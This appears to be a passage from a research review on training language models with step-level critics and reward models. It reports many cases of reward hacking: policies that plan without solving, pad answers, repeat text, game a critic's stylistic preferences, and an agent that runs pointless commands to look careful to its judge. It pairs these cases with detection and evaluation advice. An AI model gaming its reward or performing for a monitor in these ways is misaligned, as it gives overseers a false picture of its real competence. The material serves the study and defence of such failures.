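Cheng and colleagues' policy, trained with summed scores, learned to plan without solving the problem. When asked for the value of a sum of three trigonometric terms, it listed seven steps, such as rewriting the terms with identities and looking for relationships between the angles. The last step was to add up the results, but the policy never calculated any.

One training example shows how this happens. The policy wrote three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Before baseline subtraction, the summed rule gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave all the solution steps negative advantages, as low as −1.24. That update made the policy more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps had negative advantages.

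Tiwari and colleagues' other run used as its reward the last score from a small Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's answers to 2025 AIME problems, which the policy had not trained on, and scored them again.

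| Answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| From the untrained policy | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style because the rewording was meant to leave the mathematics unchanged. They call the remaining 57% the content component, but it can't reflect much progress in solving problems, because accuracy stayed close to zero. It may come from features that rewording preserves, such as the order of the steps or the amount of algebra.

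The 43% is also approximate, because they report no scores for reworded answers from the untrained policy. In their separate tests on ordinary solutions, rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If the small PRM reacts the same way, the share due to style would be about 38%.

Agents can look careful through their actions as well as their writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge workflow stages. It could require evidence of repeated attempts at a fix, and they worried that an agent would rerun the same test for show. When they removed the penalties for pointless commands, their nine-billion-parameter agent learned to needlessly print text, reread the same things and run placeholder commands. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalties.

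Accuracy alone would not have revealed this exploit, because the agent still improved when trained without the penalties. Its share of software problems solved rose from 44.0% before training to 49.4%, less than half the increase achieved with the penalties. The comparison was too short to show whether the rituals would eventually have lowered accuracy.

Some habits that a critic rewards are also useful. Cheng and colleagues point out that backtracking and checking one's work can improve reasoning. In another run, Tan and colleagues trained a policy using both outcomes and the rubric judge. An explicit check appeared in 47.7% of its right answers, compared with 22.7% after training on outcomes alone. These figures cover olympiad problems that both policies solved, so they don't show how often a check caught a mistake.

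### How quickly training collapses

| Study | Reward | What the policy learned | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Summed PRM scores | Planning without solving | Collapse at update 25 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Verdict of a step-checking critic, any format | Appending solved problems | Full reward within 50–100 updates |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Lowest score from the Qwen PRM | One opening sentence | Full reward within 100 updates |
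| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum rule, PRM alone | Polite or empty replies | Around update 270 |
| Tan and colleagues | Rubric score for whole answers | Long answers ending in filler | Length from update 300, collapse after 600 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum rule with doubled PRM scores, some true answers | Repetition | Updates 361–365 |

These numbers are only roughly comparable, because each update covers 512 answers in Cheng and colleagues' runs and 1,024 in Tan and colleagues'. They still support the earlier warning about short trials. The minimum rule would have looked safe after 200 updates, and the rubric judge would have looked successful at update 300, when accuracy had risen to 44.0% and the long answers were only starting to appear.

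True answers did not always prevent a collapse. When Cheng and colleagues added them for a tenth of the problems, the summed rule still failed at update 25. Gao and colleagues had true answers for every problem, and their policy still learned to pad its solutions.

The last run in the table shows that a policy can exploit outcome checks too. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores and kept true answers for a tenth of the problems. Up to update 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training went on normally. At update 361, some answers that the outcome verifier accepted also began to repeat heavily or hit the length limit. By update 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed. Fewer than 2,600 answers separated the first sign from the collapse, so someone who checked the charts once a day would have missed the warning.

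The verifier checks only the final result, and the PRM also missed the repetition, probably because its training data contained nothing like it. Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive answers no outcome reward, but this did not help much because their detector looked for identical stretches of text, and the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

They conclude that the repetitive right answers caused the collapse. The timing is consistent with that, but the repetition could also be an early symptom of a policy that was already breaking down, and their unsuccessful fix doesn't show which explanation is right. The evidence also comes from a single run with an unusually heavy critic.

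Rahman and colleagues saw a related failure when they replaced true answers with the majority answer among 16 attempts. At first, training worked as well as it did with true answers, but it collapsed after about 150 updates because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### How much these runs prove

The policies in these failures had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A larger policy might solve more problems legitimately and gain less from exploits, or it might find subtler exploits.

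Tiwari and colleagues' problems were also much too hard for their policy. It could solve almost no AIME problems before training, so changing how its answers looked was probably the easiest way to raise the reward. Their runs are good evidence about what those two PRMs reward, but weak evidence about what a policy would do with problems it can solve half the time. A policy can also collapse on easier problems. Gao and colleagues' policy could solve about a quarter of its test problems before training, and Tan and colleagues' reached 44.0% before it collapsed.

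Many of the worst cases used the critic's scores as the only reward, but several runs from 2026 with better safeguards went well. Tan and colleagues kept the judge from their failed first run but used its scores only to compare correct answers with one another. On olympiad problems, the seven-billion-parameter model then reached 51.3%, compared with 46.3% when trained on outcomes alone, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 59.8%, compared with 54.3%. Because the failed and successful runs used the same smaller model and judge, the way the scores entered the reward must explain most of the difference between those runs.

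Answers in the successful seven-billion-parameter run still grew to about 4,600 tokens, so the judge may have been mainly rewarding length. Tan and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's score with the length of the answer, again only among right answers. Accuracy peaked at 47.0% and fell to 40.5% by update 1,090. At that point, a matched run with the judge was at 49.7%, and outcomes alone gave 43.0%. Random scores did worse still, at 37.4% and 38.5%. The judge's scores therefore carried useful information beyond length, though some of the extra text may still have been padding.

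The largest policy in these studies, the 27-billion-parameter agent of Wang and colleagues, also improved. Its score rose from 83.0% to 84.2% on a set of software problems and from 69.6% to 77.3% on a test of command-line work. Its training had strong safeguards. It penalised pointless commands and kept the stage rewards too small for a failed run to score higher than a successful one. The stage rewards also counted only when every run in a group had failed or at least three quarters had succeeded. Wang and colleagues report almost none of the behaviour that their penalties target, but this is little evidence about exploits that nobody had listed. They compared their method with outcome-only training at nine billion parameters but not at 27 billion, so the larger agent's gains might have come from outcome rewards alone.

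Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence that a critic can succeed without true answers. With the format check in place, their verdict-only rule, using the critic that wrote out its reasons, scored 47.4% over six tests, compared with 43.9% for true answers. This critic judged a finished solution, so it could reject a reply that stopped after "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues' PRM had to score those words without knowing what came next. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that critics that write out their reasoning might avoid this problem. However, the successful reward used only the critic's overall verdict, and the exploits that changed the number of steps appeared when Rahman and colleagues also used the step marks.

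### What to log

As in the trial run, the clearest warning is a critic's score that rises while held-out accuracy does not. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the critic. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, outcome-only training improved an agent for 15 updates, then lost nearly all the gain by update 20. Tan and colleagues' outcome-only run fell from 46.3% at update 750 to 43.0% at update 1,090. Comparing the critic-trained model with the outcome-only copy helps to distinguish a bad critic from unstable training.

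Length alone is a poor warning sign of exploitation. It rose in the padding runs and fell when the policy gave polite replies, but it also rose in Tan and colleagues' successful run. Logging length and repetition separately for right and wrong answers is more useful. This let Cheng and colleagues date the first repetitive right answers to update 361, when wrong answers had been repetitive all along.

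The training code should check these figures at every update and pause training when one of them jumps. It should also save the policy often. Cheng and colleagues saved a copy every 50 updates, so the one from update 350 would have predated the collapse at update 365. Someone should still regularly read the answers the critic scores highest, because the logs cover only patterns that a developer anticipated.

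| Sign | What it probably means | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's score rises while held-out accuracy stalls or falls behind the outcome-only copy | The policy is exploiting the critic | Pause, return to an earlier copy and read the wrong answers with the highest scores |
| Accuracy falls in the outcome-only copy as well | Training itself is unstable | Check the training settings before blaming the critic |
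| Steps per answer rise while accuracy does not | Padding, or splitting work into trivial steps | Test the reward formula on a solution with and without extra steps |
| Steps per answer fall towards one | The formula penalises steps, or the policy avoids the mark that separates them | Correct the formula or split answers in another way |
| Replies become very short or lack a final answer | The critic finds no fault in empty text | Give such replies no reward and add true answers for some problems |
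| The same sentences appear in answers to unrelated problems | The policy has learned a template that the critic likes | Return to an earlier copy and test the critic on the template |
| Text follows the final answer, or an answer has several boxed results | The policy is appending problems it can solve | Reject answers that break a fixed format |
| Right answers start to repeat themselves or hit the length limit | The outcome check accepts repetition, and collapse may be close | Pause at once, return to an earlier copy and reduce the critic's weight |
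| Rewording lowers scores much more than it did before training | Part of the gain is style | Score reworded answers from the trained and untrained policies, and retrain or replace the critic |
| An agent repeats commands or prints fixed text | The agent is performing for the judge | Penalise those commands without rewarding their absence |
| Answers lengthen while held-out accuracy rises | Useful extra work, padding or both | Continue, but have people read a sample of right answers |

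## Judging after training whether the problem shrank or moved

Even if a training run ends with higher accuracy and no warning signs, the developer won't know whether unsound steps became rarer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers and another for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for running well past the reference's length. The step-trained model solved 63.7% of the test problems, and the outcome-trained model solved 53.8%. But the reasoning was coherent in only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one.

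The reasoning figures come from 45 problems, so 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions. According to the abstract, step rewards led to more valid reasoning, but the paper's table contradicts this. The two models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o classified them and often found contradictions in the step-trained model's long solutions, and faulty derivations and arithmetic in the outcome-trained model's. A copy trained with 90% of its reward from steps and 10% from the answer reached 61.1% accuracy, with 60% of its reasoning valid. The most accurate model had the worst reasoning, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked it.

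### What to hold fixed and what to count

A fair test extends the earlier trial run to full length, with matched copies of one base model trained with and without the critic. It also uses the same rule to choose which saved copy of each model to evaluate. In the CriticSearch experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw outcome-only training collapse after about 400 updates, while training with the critic continued to improve. They evaluated each model at update 800 or at its last saved copy before a collapse. Some of the critic's advantage may therefore come from a longer run, which is a real benefit of stability but doesn't show that the agent learned to search better.

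Blinded judges then mark the steps in a sample of solutions from both models and sort the errors by type. The developer should count errors per attempt as well as per right answer, and repeat the count on problems that both models solve. A better model solves harder problems, where right answers more often contain errors, so the overall share of its right answers that contain errors can rise even if its reasoning improved on every problem. Error counts also miss steps that are correct but don't contribute to the answer. If the aim was to remove those, the developer also has to run the resampling test on a sample from each model.

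The same rule must split both models' solutions into steps. A solution with fewer steps gives a judge fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so merging steps would look like better reasoning. When Xie and colleagues trained SRaR without normalising the step scores across rollouts, the policy put its whole solution, more than 4,000 tokens in one example, under the heading "Step 1".

Above all, the evaluator should share neither training data nor a teacher model with the critic. CAPO's results show why. With a right answer worth 2, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 30.2% over three maths tests when the penalty on wrong steps was 1, but 26.2% when it was 5. Xie and colleagues report that when the penalty was too heavy, answers grew longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell, because the policy wrote long runs of simple, correct steps. Yet they also cite the same two signs,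 longer answers and a rising reward per token, as evidence that CAPO's normal setting teaches coherent reasoning. A developer therefore can't use these signs to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

### Fewer miracle steps and more harmless slips

Mang and colleagues come closer to the right comparison with their Rubric Reward Model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem and scored sample solutions against it. The team trained a four-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores, then used its score in place of the outcome reward to train a policy of the same size. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical policy on final answers alone. The reward model scores whole solutions, so it isn't strictly a step-level critic, but the team counted how often each kind of unsound reasoning appeared under each reward, which is what a developer most needs to know.

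| Error in right-answer solutions | Outcome reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |
| Total of these four | 687 | 448 | −35% |

The increase in the fourth row is mostly good news. In one problem, a procedure moves a point by two reflections and a shift, and the solver must work back from the sixth position to the starting point. The outcome-trained model mistook each move for a full round of the procedure. It got the right answer only because the point returns to its starting place every two rounds. The rubric-trained model proved that fact and used it, then miscopied a coordinate while checking its answer. Both solutions count as flawed, but only the outcome-trained model's answer depended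 on its error. Mang and colleagues also attribute the increase to slips, which longer derivations leave more room for.

However, the counts leave out every flawed solution to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could never have corrected those. This omission is serious because a policy that learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly would produce errors of exactly this kind. The omission could also be large, since in a separate test 17.6% of the solutions that received full marks from the reward model were flawed.

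The human labels, which the team collected to check Gemini, don't have this gap. Each policy appears to have made 660 attempts, four on each of 165 problems.

| Human verdict | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 152 | 153 |
| Flawed share of right answers | 37.7% | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained policy produced 53 more sound solutions than the other policy and about the same number of flawed ones. Its share of flawed solutions was 4.2 points lower, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors, or less after allowing for repeated attempts at the same problems. The two tables can both be right. A solution can contain several faults, so each flawed solution may now contain fewer of them, and the counts of error types appear to come from a larger sample. But a reader who saw only the 71% drop would expect a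 much bigger fall in flawed solutions than the experts found. For a five-point fall from this level to reach two standard errors, each policy would need about 740 right-answer solutions.

The headline result is that verified Pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. The gap between this figure and the ordinary pass rate, which counts right answers regardless of reasoning, shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so the ordinary rate rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. That rise accounts for 26 of the 36 points gained, and the narrower gap accounts for about 10. Because the measure requires only one success in 1,024 attempts, it doesn't show how often a single answer rests on a shortcut.

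### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and then judged the trained policies. If Gemini overlooks some kind of error, the rubrics may omit it, the policy may keep making it, and the final count will miss it. Mang and colleagues therefore compared Gemini's verdicts with the experts' separately for each policy. Overall agreement was 88.4% for the rubric-trained policy and 87.9% for the outcome-trained one. Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of the rubric-trained policy's sound solutions and 16% of the outcome-trained policy's.

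Gemini accepted only 1 of the rubric-trained policy's 153 flawed solutions, compared with 8 of the outcome-trained policy's 152. If anything, its errors favoured the outcome-trained policy, and Pass@1024 would magnify that advantage. If a policy reached the right answer to a problem 20 times, always by flawed reasoning, these miss rates would give Gemini a 66% chance of accepting at least one of the 20 solutions from the outcome-trained policy and a 12% chance from the rubric-trained one. The true gain in verified solutions could therefore be larger than reported, although nine missed solutions are too few to estimate these rates well.

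This check answers the concern about favouritism fairly well, but it can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of Gemini, which wrote it, because the outcome-trained policy had no input from Gemini. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that having Gemini score steps directly, without rubrics, would have taken about 200 calls per problem instead of one. The distinction may not matter to a developer with access to a strong teacher, but a developer with only a weak one can't assume the same gains.

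Their argument that the longer answers aren't padding is weaker. They report a correlation of −0.24 between an answer's length and whether Gemini verified it. But harder problems lead to both longer answers and more errors, so this correlation could appear even if the reward model had encouraged padding. A better check would compare answers to the same problem, to see whether longer ones get higher rubric scores without being sounder.

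### What SRaR removed and what training added

Xie and colleagues evaluated SRaR's effect on reasoning quality by comparing it with Rubrics as Rewards (RaR). In their setup, RaR used the same rubrics and judge as SRaR but gave each solution a single score. The comparison therefore shows what step-level credit adds to a rubric reward, but not what a critic adds to outcome rewards. They also trained an outcome-only model, which averaged 67.3% over six maths tests, compared with 69.0% for RaR and 72.5% for SRaR, but they left it out of their tables on step errors and looping.

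The share of attempts with a right answer and every step correct rose from 34.5% under RaR to 46.7% under SRaR. These figures come from one attempt at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME.

| Answer and steps | Untrained | RaR | SRaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all steps correct | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Right, at least one step wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, all steps correct | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong, at least one step wrong | 22 | 13 | 13 |

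The team excluded one RaR solution because it had no readable steps. The increase from 10 to 14 solutions is about one standard error. Xie and colleagues stress that none of SRaR's right answers contained a wrong step, but with only 14 right answers, the true rate of right answers with a wrong step could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. RaR's rate was 2 in 12, and the untrained model's was 0 in 4. One SRaR solution they display has every step judged correct but includes the remark "our calculation of 2907 should be correct", so someone should read the calculation before counting that step as sound.

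The looping figures are based on much more data, with 32 attempts at each of the same 30 problems. A solution counted as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at Step 1, repeated a step heading, or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. Running the step judge on those 960 solutions would have given a much more reliable count of step errors.

| | Untrained | RaR | SRaR |
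|---|---|---|---|
| Looping solutions | 56.8% | 48.1% | 26.5% |
| Self-correction phrases per solution | 0.9 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy when looping | 25.9% | 24.2% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy when not looping | 16.1% | 53.4% | 52.8% |

The untrained model looped most often but hardly ever corrected itself. It averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution, so at most about 4% of its solutions could have contained more than 20, and nearly all its loops must have been repeated headings or text. Under SRaR, loops of all kinds made up 26.5%, so that sort of repetition fell by at least half, but self-correction became about 16 times as common as before training. Training therefore reduced one kind of loop and added a habit that can cause another, though SRaR added less of that habit than RaR did. Without figures for the outcome-only model, we can't tell whether the rubrics caused the habit or whether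 any reinforcement training would have.

SRaR's looping solutions were right much more often than RaR's, and some of the extra self-correction may have been useful. In the last row, solutions that didn't loop were no more accurate under SRaR than under RaR, so SRaR's advantage on this test came from looping less and from recovering more often after looping. This better fits a policy that learned when to stop than one that learned to reason more soundly. Alternatively, SRaR may have stopped looping on hard problems, which would lower its accuracy in the non-looping group. Comparing the two models problem by problem would show which explanation is right.

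### Agents, code and null results

For agents and code, the available comparisons mostly report success rates. Jung and colleagues compared their own method with ordinary GRPO and with CriticSearch's credit assignment, in which a model judges every action. With a two-billion-parameter policy, the judge's credit averaged 54.3% over three tasks, against 54.1% for GRPO. It did 2.9 points better than GRPO on searching for answers and 3.3 points worse on online shopping. With a four-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 62.3%, against 60.1% for GRPO. These figures don't measure whether the agents took fewer redundant or misleading actions. In the original CriticSearch experiments, Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring this by tracking the share of valid actions early in training, but that is not a count of redundant searches.

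Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison on 12,000 programming problems, using unit tests as the outcome check. SRaR averaged 59.3% across four benchmarks and outcome-only training averaged 59.0%, with SRaR slightly ahead on three benchmarks and slightly behind on the fourth. Unit tests may already provide most of the useful signal. But a policy that had stopped hard-coding expected outputs could easily have the same pass rate as one that hadn't, so a developer would have to look for hard-coded outputs directly, for example by running the programs on hidden inputs.

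Step rewards can also fail outright. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many attempts at them, none of which helped with any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. The team split reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer both separately and together. They took step scores from a language model, from matching intermediate values against known ones, and from the model's own uncertainty. Scores that looked plausible for linear algebra didn't carry over to logical inference. The account is a short appendix, and most failures of this kind probably never get published, so the published gains are likely to overstate how much critics help.

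A single training run can make a method look better or worse than it is. Palandye and colleagues found that giving steps a tenth of the reward lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 49.3%, while giving them half raised it to 57.4%. They suspect that the two reward signals conflict. Results may also vary by several points between runs, which is a good reason to train each version with at least three random seeds.

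### Why clean reasoning becomes weaker evidence

A critic that reads the reasoning trains the policy in how its reasoning reads. Afterwards, a solution with no visible fault says less about how the policy found its answer. Take an evaluator like Gemini, which accepted 83% of sound solutions and 3% of flawed ones, and a policy whose right answers are sound 65% of the time. The chance that an accepted solution is sound is

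$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.83}{0.65 \times 0.83 + 0.35 \times 0.03} \approx 98\%.$$

If training taught the policy to write flawed solutions that the evaluator accepts 30% of the time, the figure would drop to 84%. The share of solutions accepted would rise from 55% to 64%, even though the reasoning would be no sounder.

The human check by Mang and colleagues found no sign of this after 200 updates. But human experts also judge only the written solution. A rubric that requires an explicit link between steps penalises an unexplained jump to a remembered answer. Training on it can lead the policy either to derive the answer or to write a plausible link to the one it remembers. Writing a plausible link would lower the count of miracle steps without removing the shortcut.

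Some tests don't depend on how the solution reads. A developer can change the numbers in problems the policy has probably seen, so that a remembered answer is wrong, and compare how far accuracy falls for the two trained models. Asking both models for answers without reasoning, as Mang and colleagues did with the outcome-trained model, shows whether the shortcut is still available, though not whether the policy uses it. Cutting the reasoning short, as Yu and colleagues did, shows whether the answer depends on the reasoning. If miracle steps have become rare but accuracy falls just as far when the numbers change, the policy has probably learned to write plausible steps for answers it still recalls.

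### Reaching a verdict

The developer should choose the targeted error and the size of change that matters before looking at the results. If the two models differ by less than about two standard errors, the developer should conclude that the sample was too small, as with SRaR's fully correct solutions. In Mang and colleagues' experiment, miracle steps were clearly less common among the solutions they counted, but the experts' labels don't establish whether flawed solutions as a whole were less common too. Of these cases, the half-billion-parameter model trained on step rewards alone comes closest to "made worse", despite its ten extra points of accuracy.

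| Verdict | Targeted error | Other measurements | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Falls to about the level that the evaluator's false alarms would produce | No other error or idle habit increases; accuracy at least matches the outcome-only model; tests that don't read the reasoning improve too | Keep the critic, and repeat the count after further training |
| Reduced | Falls by more than two standard errors, including on problems that both models solve | Other errors increase by less than the targeted one falls, or the new ones are harmless slips | Keep the critic if the gain justifies its cost |
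| Moved | Falls | Another error or habit increases by about as much; flawed solutions collect among those the critic passes; or accuracy falls just as far when the numbers change | Change the critic or the reward formula, then train again from the base model |
| Made worse | Rises, or falls while serious errors as a whole increase | Accuracy may drop below the outcome-only model's, or may rise and hide the damage | Return to outcome rewards |
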